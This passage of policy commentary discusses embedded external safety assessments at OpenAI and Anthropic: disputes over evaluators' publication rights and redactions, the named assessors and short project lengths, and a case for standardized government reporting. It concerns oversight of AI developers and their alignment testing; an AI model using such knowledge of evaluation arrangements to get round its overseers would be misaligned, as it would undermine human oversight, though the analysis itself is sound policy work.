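The right to publish has been harder to agree on than access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted only confidential information and let evaluators disclose that it had made major redactions.

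On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The projects are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project with a team of six, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

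Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that access "based on what each evaluation needs" falls short of what Altman promised. Under Apollo's terms, which he quotes, OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so, which is valuable because a regulator could treat a refusal as grounds for an inquiry.

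These assessments wouldn't replace a quarterly return. OpenAI's first four concentrate on alignment and safeguards, so no assessor has been publicly assigned to check how much research OpenAI's agents do. Four months is also too short to establish a trend. Reuters also reports that the companies have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but METR could then have one team that understood Anthropic and another that understood OpenAI, and nobody who had seen both. A government that collected the same 20 figures from every developer could at least compare them, and it could send the embedded teams to check entries that looked odd.
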